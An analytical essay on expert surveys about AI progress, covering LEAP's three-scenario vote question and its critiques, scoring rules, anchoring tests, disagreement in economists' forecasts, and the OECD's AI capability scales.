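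The two LEAP waves from May to July 2026 used the scenarios only as assumptions for other forecasts. Those forecasts give some idea of how much it matters whether the chance of rapid progress is 10 or 20 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid would add about one year to the overall forecast. In the institute's wave on major risks, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent under slow progress and 10 per cent under rapid. The same move would have a proportionally larger effect here, adding 0.8 percentage points to a risk that starts at a few per cent.

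### Why respondents predicted a vote

Murphy's reply to Bouchard gave one reason for the format: after a panel votes, the Institute can work out whose forecasts were closest and reward accuracy. Asking people which scenario they expected would have been simpler, but nobody could have scored their answers.

Ezra Karger, an author of both studies, gave another argument in an exchange with titotal. Suppose a panellist will choose "rapid" in 2030 whatever happens. His own view is of little use, but he may still know his colleagues well enough to predict their answers. If his pay depends on accuracy, he has a reason to report that prediction honestly. A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that questions about other people can also make it easier to give an unpopular answer, because respondents do not have to present it as their own belief.

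The vote may be difficult to organize. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year panel. It started in 2025, so it would end in 2028, well before the vote. The Institute will have to extend or reconvene the panel, and some original members will presumably be missing. Forecasters in 2025 therefore had to predict the opinions of a group without knowing who would be in it.

Voters will also use the best-match rule, so a scenario can win without coming true. A 20 per cent chance that the rapid scenario will be the best match is compatible with a much smaller chance that AI will reach most of that scenario's milestones, including the plumbing milestone.

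### Why a vote share is not a probability

The first version of the LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. titotal pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario, not how likely it was. Even a consistent expert would usually give different numbers for the share and the probability.

titotal illustrated this with an expert who thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 77 per cent chance of something slower. She does not entirely trust the panel. If progress is rapid, she expects 90 per cent of panellists to say so, and if it is not, she expects 20 per cent to choose rapid anyway. She is therefore predicting a vote that will come out at either 90 or 20 per cent, and her best answer depends on how the Institute scores it.

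According to titotal, the Institute uses squared error, which means that it squares the difference between the forecast and the result. Large mistakes then cost much more than small ones, and the best answer is the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36.1 per cent

If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be the median result. She thinks there is a more than three-quarters chance that the vote will come out at 20 per cent, so her best answer would be 20. Answering 36 instead would bring her 16 points closer to the result if progress were rapid, but 16 points further away if it were not, which she thinks is more than three times as likely.

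Her belief about AI is the same in both cases, yet she should answer 36 under one scoring rule and 20 under the other, and neither number is the 23 per cent probability she gives to rapid progress. Readers also can't infer an expert's probability from her answer alone. Under squared error, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23 per cent would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4 per cent chance, because 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 is about 23. An expert who trusted the panel completely, and so expected either everyone or no one to choose rapid, would give the same answer if she believed the chance was 23 per cent.

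The wording of the economics survey avoids much of this problem. titotal's expert would expect rapid to win the vote if it got 90 per cent and lose if it got 20 per cent. She therefore gives rapid a 23 per cent chance of being the most common choice, the same chance she gives rapid progress. The two numbers would differ only if she thought the majority might be wrong. Karger and colleagues began their survey in October 2025, before titotal or Bouchard had criticized the LEAP question, so the better wording was not a response to their criticism.

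The difference in wording could account for some of the gap between the 23 per cent in LEAP's first wave and the 14 per cent among economists. Experts who think rapid progress is unlikely will still expect some panellists to choose it, which pushes the predicted share above the probability. But the same effect should raise the figure for slow progress, which was lower in LEAP than in the economics survey, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

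All of this assumes that people answered the question as written. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, realized during the argument over Bouchard's post that he had misread the question as asking how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. He withdrew most of his earlier argument that the published figure should make Bouchard take rapid progress more seriously. If a superforecaster could make this mistake, many members of the public probably did too. titotal concluded that the results will always need a caveat because nobody knows how each respondent read the question.

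Mathers kept part of his argument. Bouchard considered the rapid scenario less likely than 1 in 10,000. Experts who shared that view would be unlikely to expect nearly a quarter of a panel of specialists to declare in 2030 that rapid progress had happened, unless they thought very little of their colleagues' judgment. The vote shares are poor estimates of probability, but they suggest that most panellists don't regard rapid progress as almost impossible.

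### The replies and corrections

Bouchard had raised a simpler objection to the reporting in November 2025. Respondents had considered which scenario would best match the world, but the report presented the results as the probability of the scenario itself. Connacher Murphy at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the future vote stands in for what really happens. He then agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

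The Institute's staff changed the report after titotal raised the argument with them. According to the corrected sentence, the average expert thinks 23 per cent of LEAP panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The Institute made the same correction in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as Bouchard noted in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the new wording that December in a summary of the survey on his blog. Even with this wording, a hurried reader could easily mistake the 23 per cent for a probability.

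Karger argued that the error titotal pointed out had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the other findings stood. But only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and this was the one readers were most likely to quote.

titotal proposed replacing the question with several shorter ones. Respondents would give their own probability for each scenario, then the chance that the panel would choose it most often, and then the share of the panel that would recognize each scenario if it came about. The Institute could score the last two in 2030. The first could not be scored in the same way, but it would record what people actually believe, and comparing it with the others would show how far they trust the panel.

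This would separate people who give the same answer to the existing LEAP question for different reasons. One panellist might predict a 50 per cent vote for rapid because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will be nearly unanimous either way. Another might predict the same vote because he thinks the panel will split evenly whatever happens. Their answers to titotal's question would be very different.

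### Whether the options pushed answers upwards

Bouchard's main complaint was that even the lowest scenario was too ambitious. She worried that labelling it "slow" would make it seem like the least anyone could reasonably expect. Psychologists call it anchoring when the first number or description people see pulls their later judgements towards it. A person who expected AI to stall might then feel that she should give some weight to the moderate scenario, even though the rules told her to treat a stall as slow.

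Benjamin Tereick thought this unlikely to have had much effect, because respondents who found the slow scenario implausibly ambitious should have given it far more than 28 per cent. Bouchard replied that someone could argue this whatever the results were. If respondents had given slow 95 per cent, someone could have said that they had seen through the framing and reported their real views. Answers to this version of the question can't show how respondents would have answered a different version.

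She gave two examples of wording that greatly changed people's answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of very powerful AI by 2047 when asked about automating all tasks, but by 2116 when asked about automating all occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself found that people's median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events.

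Neither example closely resembles the three-scenario question. Murphy thought that the extinction result arose because very small probabilities are especially hard to measure, and that people could reasonably distinguish tasks from occupations. But both examples show that survey designers can badly misjudge which wording changes matter, and Murphy agreed that framing always has some influence.

Disagreement over how much AI can do in the slow scenario also makes the answers harder to interpret. Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached that level, so a vote for slow from them predicts almost no further progress in five years. Bouchard could cast the same vote and expect enormous progress. The 28 per cent is an average over people with both views and everyone in between. Researchers could at least compare the two groups if they asked separately what AI can do now, as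 one commenter on Bouchard's post suggested.

Bouchard found the panellists' written reasons more useful than their numbers. One person who favoured the moderate scenario relied on measurements by METR, an organization that tracks the time horizon of AI systems. Bouchard thinks one can learn nothing significant about AGI from these measurements. Two people who disagree about that can argue productively, but they wouldn't know where to start if they knew only that one had written 50 per cent and the other 10. She suggested long, open-ended interviews with experts, but accepted that these might be too expensive.

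### Comparing the answers with other forecasts

Tereick also argued that if the options had a strong effect, the scenario answers should be inconsistent with the answers to LEAP's other questions. Some of those questions, such as the Technological Richter Scale, allow for very little progress. Panellists could have ranked AI well below credit cards on that scale, but most expected it to have a large impact. This supports Tereick's argument, because people who expect AI to be one of the most important technologies of the century probably did not need a leading question to make them optimistic about 2030.

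In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive and, in a separate question, when AGI would arrive. An advantage of asking for a date, rather than a choice among three descriptions of 2030, is that it distinguishes someone who expects rapid progress in 2033 from someone who expects it in 2090. The Forecasting Research Institute included the AGI forecasts in its published highlights, but not the dates for the rapid scenario.

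For that question, AGI meant a system on sale that can outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and a 25 per cent chance that this agreement, if reached, would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. In February, the median LEAP expert also gave a 20 per cent chance to rapid progress, but by the end of 2030.

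The AGI standard is stricter than the rapid scenario because it covers every non-physical occupation, but it allows a higher cost and requires no robots. Even so, it is surprising that experts consider AGI by 2039 no more likely than a scenario for 2030 in which AI outperforms the best people at most things. The best-match rule probably explains much of this, because the rapid scenario counts as the best match if AI is merely closer to it than to the moderate one. If so, readers who take the 20 per cent as the chance of the world described in the rapid scenario are overestimating what the experts expect.

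The other comparison concerns software. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI system would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. If the chance of failure is the same for every hour of work, that system would succeed at half of tasks that take about 25 hours. The task length at which AI succeeds half the time is about 8 hours in the slow scenario and at least 270 in the moderate one. The median expert therefore thought it at least as likely as not that AI's software ability in 2030 would be closer to slow than to moderate. Yet the panel's median probability for the slow scenario overall was only 24 per cent, even though the moderate scenario also requires large advances in robotics.

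Tereick said anchoring would produce this kind of mismatch, but it's also possible that the experts were too cautious about software. They expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported on 8 May, before the survey had closed, that an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Freelance jobs may also be easier or harder for AI than METR's tasks. The comparison is a reason to test the scenario question, but it can't show which set of answers was wrong.

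### How to test for anchoring

Researchers could find out by randomly splitting the panel in half. One half would see the existing three scenarios, and the other would also see a fourth, in which AI in 2030 can do little more than it could in 2025. Under the best-match rule, everyone who chooses the fourth scenario should otherwise have chosen slow, so the answers for moderate and rapid should stay the same.

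Suppose that the first half gives 28 per cent to slow, 49 to moderate and 23 to rapid. If the second half gives 10 per cent to the new scenario and 18 to slow, the missing option made no difference to the rest. But if they give 45 per cent to those two together and 15 to rapid, the choice of options changed the forecasts. That would show how much confidence to place in either number for rapid. It would not prove that the lower one was right, since adding a pessimistic option might pull answers down just as leaving it out pulled them up.

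The panel of 231 experts is large enough to split in half and compare the two groups' answers. If answers varied as much as they did in February 2026, this comparison would probably detect a shift of 5 or 6 points in the average for the rapid scenario. The same comparison among the 706 members of the public who took part in that wave could detect a shift of about 2 points.

Other versions could replace the word "slow" with a neutral letter, or show each scenario alone to a different group and ask whether AI will have progressed at least that far by 2030. Everyone in the economics survey saw the earlier LEAP averages, and a similar experiment could show them to only half of the respondents. Murphy told Bouchard that LEAP already includes tests of framing and that the Institute would publish the results.

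## Surveys of separate domains, and how disagreement shapes scenarios

Most LEAP questions concern a single domain, so panellists don't have to weigh weak AI performance in robotics, for example, against strong performance in mathematics. In the panel's first three waves, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked about mathematics, drug discovery, driverless cars and the use of AI at work, among other subjects. Experts disagreed widely about all of these.

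| Question | Lower quartile | Median expert | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| The same by the end of 2030 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| The same by the end of 2040 | 30 | 60 | 81 |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
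| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9 | 18 | 30 |

*All figures in per cent. A quarter of experts gave the lower quartile or less, and a quarter gave the upper quartile or more.*

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions that were unsolved in 2000, and only one had been solved by mid-2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts forecast the chance that AI would help solve another by 2040. The most confident tenth gave at least 95 per cent, and the least confident tenth gave 15 per cent or less. Confident experts often cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. They also cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician on the panel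 replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. Many sceptics noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which would rule out the early dates if the question depended on the award. Drug approval in the United States takes about ten years, so an expert could expect AI to design excellent drugs by 2030 and still forecast few sales. The driverless-car question is the closest of these to robotics, but the share of trips also depends on regulators and on how fast companies expand to new cities. One sceptic thought progress in Phoenix would not carry over easily to Boston.

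Neither superforecasters nor experts were consistently more optimistic about AI. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8 per cent of trips in 2030, while experts expected 20 per cent. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45 per cent of recent drug sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25 per cent. Superforecasters also expected AI to succeed at 80 per cent of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026.

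The public expected less progress than experts in 71 per cent of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. Yet on the three-scenario question, the average member of the public predicted a 26 per cent vote for rapid progress, while the average expert predicted 23 per cent. An overall label is therefore not simply the sum of people's views on each domain. Profession explained very little of the disagreement among experts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and computer scientists, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

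### General intelligence, tasks and occupations

The panel's question about AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. In a footnote to the results, the Forecasting Research Institute instead describes the test as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That would be a harder test, because the best accountant in the world is much better than one at the 90th percentile.

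Besides the 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, again assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that the panel does not agree by 2100. With that included, the median expert's overall chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens between 2050 and 2065.

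The word "every" makes the definition demanding. A system that surpassed the best lawyers, programmers and accountants would not qualify if it were still worse than good air traffic controllers. The forecast is therefore about when AI will meet the standard in the last non-physical occupation, and experts who disagree about the date may have different occupations in mind.

Bouchard's example of how wording changes answers comes from AI Impacts, a project that polls AI researchers. The survey's dates for automating all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) are 69 years apart. Karger and colleagues cite the survey, which was by Grace and colleagues and had 2,778 respondents. If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see what part of an occupation they couldn't do. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a test, while "occupation" makes them think of trust, responsibility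 and customers who want to deal with a person.

Of the three LEAP scenarios, the slow and moderate ones describe software tasks of a stated length, while the rapid one describes whole occupations. If people give much later dates for occupations than for tasks, this change in wording may make the rapid scenario seem less likely than a longer list of tasks would.

### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

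The gap between 30 and 81 per cent on the Millennium question reflects disagreement between experts. The gap between 2039 and 2065 on the AGI question mostly reflects uncertainty, because it comes from the range of dates a typical expert considered plausible. A scenario writer needs to know about both, because experts who are confident but disagree may eventually persuade one another, while debate may not help much if each of them is unsure.

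Murphy and colleagues estimated the size of each. For questions with a numerical answer, panellists gave a median and two other values, one that they thought the outcome had a 25 per cent chance of falling below and one that it had a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three numbers and pooled the curves. They could then divide the variance, a measure of how spread out the pooled forecast is, into two parts:

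total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

Suppose one expert expects driverless cars to provide 10 per cent of trips, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Another expects 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so their variances are 25 and 100, which average 62.5. Each forecast is 10 points from the mean of 20, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 162.5, and disagreement between the experts accounts for about 62 per cent of it.

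Across all the LEAP questions that allowed this calculation, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the variance and disagreement among them for 51 per cent. Disagreement made up 47 per cent for driverless trips in 2030 and 59 per cent for AI-discovered drugs in the same year. The calculation excluded the Millennium question because panellists gave a single probability for each date.

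These shares depend on the shape of the fitted curves, because panellists gave no numbers for extreme outcomes. But if the shares are roughly right, even a panel that agreed on everything would still need scenarios covering a wide range of futures, because removing half of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 30 per cent.

### Growth and employment under each scenario

In the economics survey, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress, which makes it possible to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. The median economist expected American economic growth to average 2.0 per cent a year up to 2030 under slow progress, 2.6 per cent under moderate progress and 3.3 per cent under rapid progress. The forecast without assuming a particular pace was 2.5 per cent. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected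 3.5 per cent growth under rapid progress, while the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent.

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. Economists expected it to be 61.5 per cent in 2030 under slow AI progress and 59.3 per cent under rapid progress. For 2050, they expected 59.2 and 55.0 per cent. At the current population, the 4.2-point gap in 2050 is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. As with any conditional forecast, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

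The forecasts under rapid progress also varied more. The middle half of economists expected growth of between 2.9 and 4.5 per cent by 2030. Individual economists were also unsure of their own forecasts. At the median, they gave a 10 per cent chance that growth would be below 1.2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it would be above 5.5 per cent. So economists typically did not rule out a decade of ordinary growth, even when told to assume that AI would surpass people at most things.

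### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In 2025, Cunningham argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people who predict an economic transformation and people who predict almost no change mostly share the same economic reasoning, but disagree about how fast AI capabilities will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they extended the LEAP calculation to include scenarios.

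They had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the overall forecast, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios and calculated each respondent's implied forecast for the merged one. Suppose an economist expects 2.5 per cent growth overall, gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, and expects 3.5 per cent growth if it happens. Her average for the merged scenario is therefore (2.5 − 0.1 × 3.5) / 0.9, or about 2.4 per cent. A similar calculation gives the variance.

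For some respondents the variance came out negative, which is impossible, so the researchers dropped those forecasts. They report dropping 11 to 21 per cent of economists' forecasts in the text, but about 6 to 16 per cent in their detailed table. For the general public, the share was sometimes over 40 per cent.

Having a distribution for each person in each scenario made it possible to divide the variance into four parts. Two imaginary forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent if it happens and 2.4 per cent if it doesn't.

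| Source of variance | Imaginary forecasters | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 7.8 | 78.7 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3.1 | 16.1 | 39.7 |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

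*Share of total variance in per cent. Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

The imaginary forecasters disagree mainly about how likely rapid progress is, as Cunningham would expect, but the real economists disagree far more about what would happen to the economy in a given scenario. In their forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given scenario accounts for 16.1 per cent of the variance, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.3 per cent. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounts for more of the variance than everything else combined.

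The formula helps to explain why disagreement about the scenario counts for so little:

variance from disagreement about the scenario = (gap between the scenarios' average outcomes)² × variance of the probabilities people give to rapid progress

However strongly economists disagree about the pace of AI, that disagreement can't affect their growth forecasts much if they think rapid AI would barely change growth. In the imaginary case, rapid progress adds about 5.4 points to growth, while for the economists the gap between the rapid scenario and the others is only about one point. Variance depends on the square of this gap, so even if the economists disagreed as much about the chance of rapid progress as A and B do, that disagreement would contribute almost 30 times less variance.

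Cunningham may be right about the public argument between AI companies and their critics, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. Disagreement about pace would matter a great deal among people who think rapid AI progress would mean 20 per cent growth, but the economists' survey includes few such people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out people in the AI industry with the most extreme views about capability.

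Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also affected the result, because the method counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. Economists disagreed much more about whether progress would be slow or moderate than about whether it would be rapid. The effect on growth forecasts is probably small, because median growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios. If two economists were 40 percentage points apart on the probability of slow rather than moderate progress, their growth forecasts would differ by about a quarter of a point as a result. The standard deviation of economists' growth forecasts within the merged scenario is about twice that.

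Karger and colleagues themselves raise a harder problem, which is that each scenario combines cognitive and physical abilities. Two economists who agree completely about economics might still forecast different growth under rapid progress, one 5 per cent because she imagines robots in every factory, the other 3 per cent because he imagines brilliant software and almost no robots. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics.

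Karger and colleagues think this happened only to a limited extent. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics. This makes comparisons between respondents more reliable, but it also means that some of the growth forecasts for rapid progress assume weaker robots than the text describes.

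Two further comparisons support the finding that the pace of AI progress matters little to these forecasts. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. In February 2026, LEAP's experts considered rapid progress about twice as likely as the experts in the economics survey did, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

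Disagreement also accounted for much less of the variance here than in LEAP, at about 16 per cent for growth to 2030 compared with 51 per cent. One likely reason is that everyone can start from decades of growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently. Driverless taxis have almost no such history, so experts had to decide for themselves how their share of ride-hailing trips would change from 0.27 per cent at the end of 2024.

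### Forecasts conditional on test results

Another way to locate a disagreement is to ask people how their views would change if an AI system passed a particular test. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot with 10 superforecasters and 8 people experienced in forecasting AI. The pilot focused on whether AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own development.

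The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration.

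The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups then imagined that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 per cent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent, which removed most of the gap. Imagining a high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, hardly changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected AI to achieve one by 2027.

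If nearly everyone expects AI to reach a milestone, reaching it will not help distinguish rapid progress from moderate progress. The month-long projects would be a better milestone, because some forecasters would change their minds if AI could do them.

But a test result did much less to resolve disagreement about consequences. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use in one year and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent for all four, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap.

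Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI. Superforecasters were split on this and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly. Like the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, these forecasters disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the world than about how soon it would arrive. The pilot is weak evidence on its own. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the medians are fragile because some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

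### Whether the milestones arrive together

Even perfect forecasts for each domain are not enough to work out how likely a whole scenario is. Suppose a rapid scenario has five milestones, one per domain, each with a 30 per cent chance of being reached by 2030. If the milestones are independent, the chance of reaching all five is 0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent. If either all or none of them are reached by 2030, it is 30 per cent. The scenario is more than a hundred times as likely in the second case, although the forecasts for each domain are the same.

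A more realistic view lies between these. An expert might see a 25 per cent chance of a general breakthrough, with each milestone 90 per cent likely if it happens and 10 per cent likely if it doesn't. She would still give any single milestone a 30 per cent chance overall, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

| View | All five reached | None reached | Some but not all | Chance of the robotics milestone if AI reaches the research one |
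|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.24 | 17 | 83 | 30 |
| Possible general breakthrough | 15 | 44 | 41 | 70 |
| Always together | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

*All figures in per cent.*

Uneven progress is the most likely result if the milestones are independent, and impossible if they always arrive together. Someone who thinks the domains are separate should expect to rely heavily on the best-match rule in 2030, because most futures will fit no scenario well. Three simple scenarios may be enough for someone who thinks one cause drives progress in every domain.

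Many LEAP panellists who expected rapid progress mentioned AI that improves AI, which could speed up every domain at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a LEAP wave designed to collect forecasts about this mechanism. A shared cause could also slow progress, and one panellist expected an energy shortage to hold it back in general. The obstacles to new drugs and driverless taxis, however, are mostly specific to those fields, such as a ten-year drug approval process that faster chips would not shorten.

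Survey designers could learn which view a respondent holds by also asking how likely AI is to reach the robotics milestone if it reaches the research one. The three people in the table would answer 30, 70 and 100 per cent, although they agree about each milestone separately.

### Bundling, splitting and rating

Each scenario can cover all the domains together, as the LEAP scenarios do. This approach is the easiest to explain to a minister or a survey respondent, and it works well if progress across the domains has a shared cause. Without a shared cause, the rapid scenario describes a very unlikely world, and respondents have to decide privately which parts of it to ignore.

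Splitting cognitive progress from physical progress is a compromise. Three speeds for each give nine combinations, but a writer need not use them all. The written explanations in the economics survey suggest that the most useful addition would be a scenario with rapid cognitive progress and slow robotics, because many respondents were already imagining it. An economist could then forecast growth with capable software alone and again with capable robots as well, and the difference would show how much she thinks robots would add to growth.

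Some milestones don't fit on either side of this split. A driverless taxi is a physical machine, but the hard part is mostly software. Drug discovery begins at a computer and ends with years of trials on patients. LEAP's AGI definition has a similar difficulty because it excludes physical tasks, but many mainly non-physical jobs include a few of them.

Rating each domain separately avoids having to draw this line, but combining the ratings afterwards can be misleading. Suppose that, of 100 experts, 40 expect rapid progress in research and slow progress in robotics, 40 expect the opposite, and 20 expect moderate progress in both. The median rating is "moderate" in each domain, so a scenario based on the medians would describe a future that 80 of the experts don't expect. A better method is to keep each expert's ratings together and write scenarios around the most common combinations.

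Ratings could also improve the economic calculation without adding any scenarios. After forecasting growth under rapid progress, respondents could rate the AI they had imagined on research, robotics and other abilities. If people who imagined capable robots consistently forecast higher growth, part of what Karger and colleagues count as disagreement about economics would be disagreement about AI.

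### How a writer's own timelines enter

Every scenario writer also has to decide how much AI must do before progress counts as rapid. LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, show how much this threshold affects the number of experts who expect rapid progress. Problems in FrontierMath's standard tiers resemble those a PhD student might spend several days solving. At the time of the 2025 survey, the best AI system solved 19 per cent of them. The median expert expected 75 per cent by the end of 2030, a quarter of experts expected 60 per cent or less, and 23 per cent of experts expected at least 90 per cent.

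The same forecasts can make rapid progress in mathematics look likely or unlikely, depending on how a writer defines it. If the threshold is a score of 90 per cent, the writer can report that fewer than a quarter of experts expect rapid progress. If it is just over 60 per cent, about three-quarters do. A writer who expects AI to solve nearly everything by 2030 will probably find 60 per cent unimpressive and choose the higher threshold, which makes the panel look more sceptical, while one who expects progress to stall may choose the lower threshold and make the panel look enthusiastic.

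A writer can reduce this influence by taking the thresholds from the forecasts instead. For driverless cars, slow, moderate and rapid progress could mean 10, 20 and 40 per cent of trips in 2030, which are the experts' lower quartile, median and upper quartile. Using the quartiles and median in every domain would also make the steps more comparable, because a rapid result would be about equally surprising in mathematics, medicine and transport.

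But this only replaces the writer's timelines with the panel's. Superforecasters' median forecast for the share of trips that would be driverless was 8 per cent, with quartiles of 3 and 25 per cent. If driverless cars provided 15 per cent of trips in 2030, progress would be between slow and moderate by the experts' thresholds, but between moderate and rapid by the superforecasters'.

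## Government scenarios built on capability scales

The OECD based its scenario thresholds on human abilities, rather than on a writer's own expectations or a panel's forecasts. In June 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI systems with people. An OECD paper of February 2026 used these scales to describe four possible states of AI in 2030. In June 2026 the UK government published five scenarios, which use a single scale for capability.

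### Nine abilities, five levels each

Five of the OECD scales cover mental abilities: language, creativity, problem-solving, knowledge (together with learning and memory) and metacognition (together with critical thinking). The other four cover vision, social interaction, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know enough to answer a question. Physical manipulation means handling objects, and robotic intelligence means being able to act independently in a natural environment. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the published set.

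On every scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 is full human ability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for rating abilities rather than tasks. A modern economy contains thousands of tasks, most of which need several abilities at once. Human abilities also change very little, so the scales should remain useful as AI improves. However, abilities are harder to test than tasks. Anyone can see whether a robot has emptied the dishwasher, but people have to agree on what "social perception" includes before they can rate it.

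The scale for knowledge, learning and memory shows how one level differs from the next. At level 3, a system learns the meaning of huge amounts of text or images during training and can apply it to new situations. It can summarize information and write stories and computer programs, but it can't learn in real time. At level 4, a system learns gradually from interacting with the world, notices gaps in its knowledge and decides when to explore further. The OECD gives household work and support for elderly people as examples of what it could do. If someone told a household robot not to put the good knives in the dishwasher, a level 4 robot would still know this a week later, whereas a level 3 robot would need a written reminder or more training.

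### How the experts set the levels

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used test results where good tests existed and their own judgement elsewhere, so the evidence is much better for some ratings than for others.

The experts on the vision scale examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The experts checked these results against the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. Creativity has no comprehensive test, so the experts on that scale relied on examples of what AI systems had produced. The experts on the knowledge scale studied the design of different systems and worked out what each could store, retrieve and learn.

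The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for everything else. Language models only just reached level 3 for language, as they still invented facts and reasoned poorly. The experts considered it sufficient that the models had most of the abilities in the level's description. The chapter on constructing the framework requires a system to have all aspects of the ability up to its level, a stricter rule that would presumably have kept language models at level 2.

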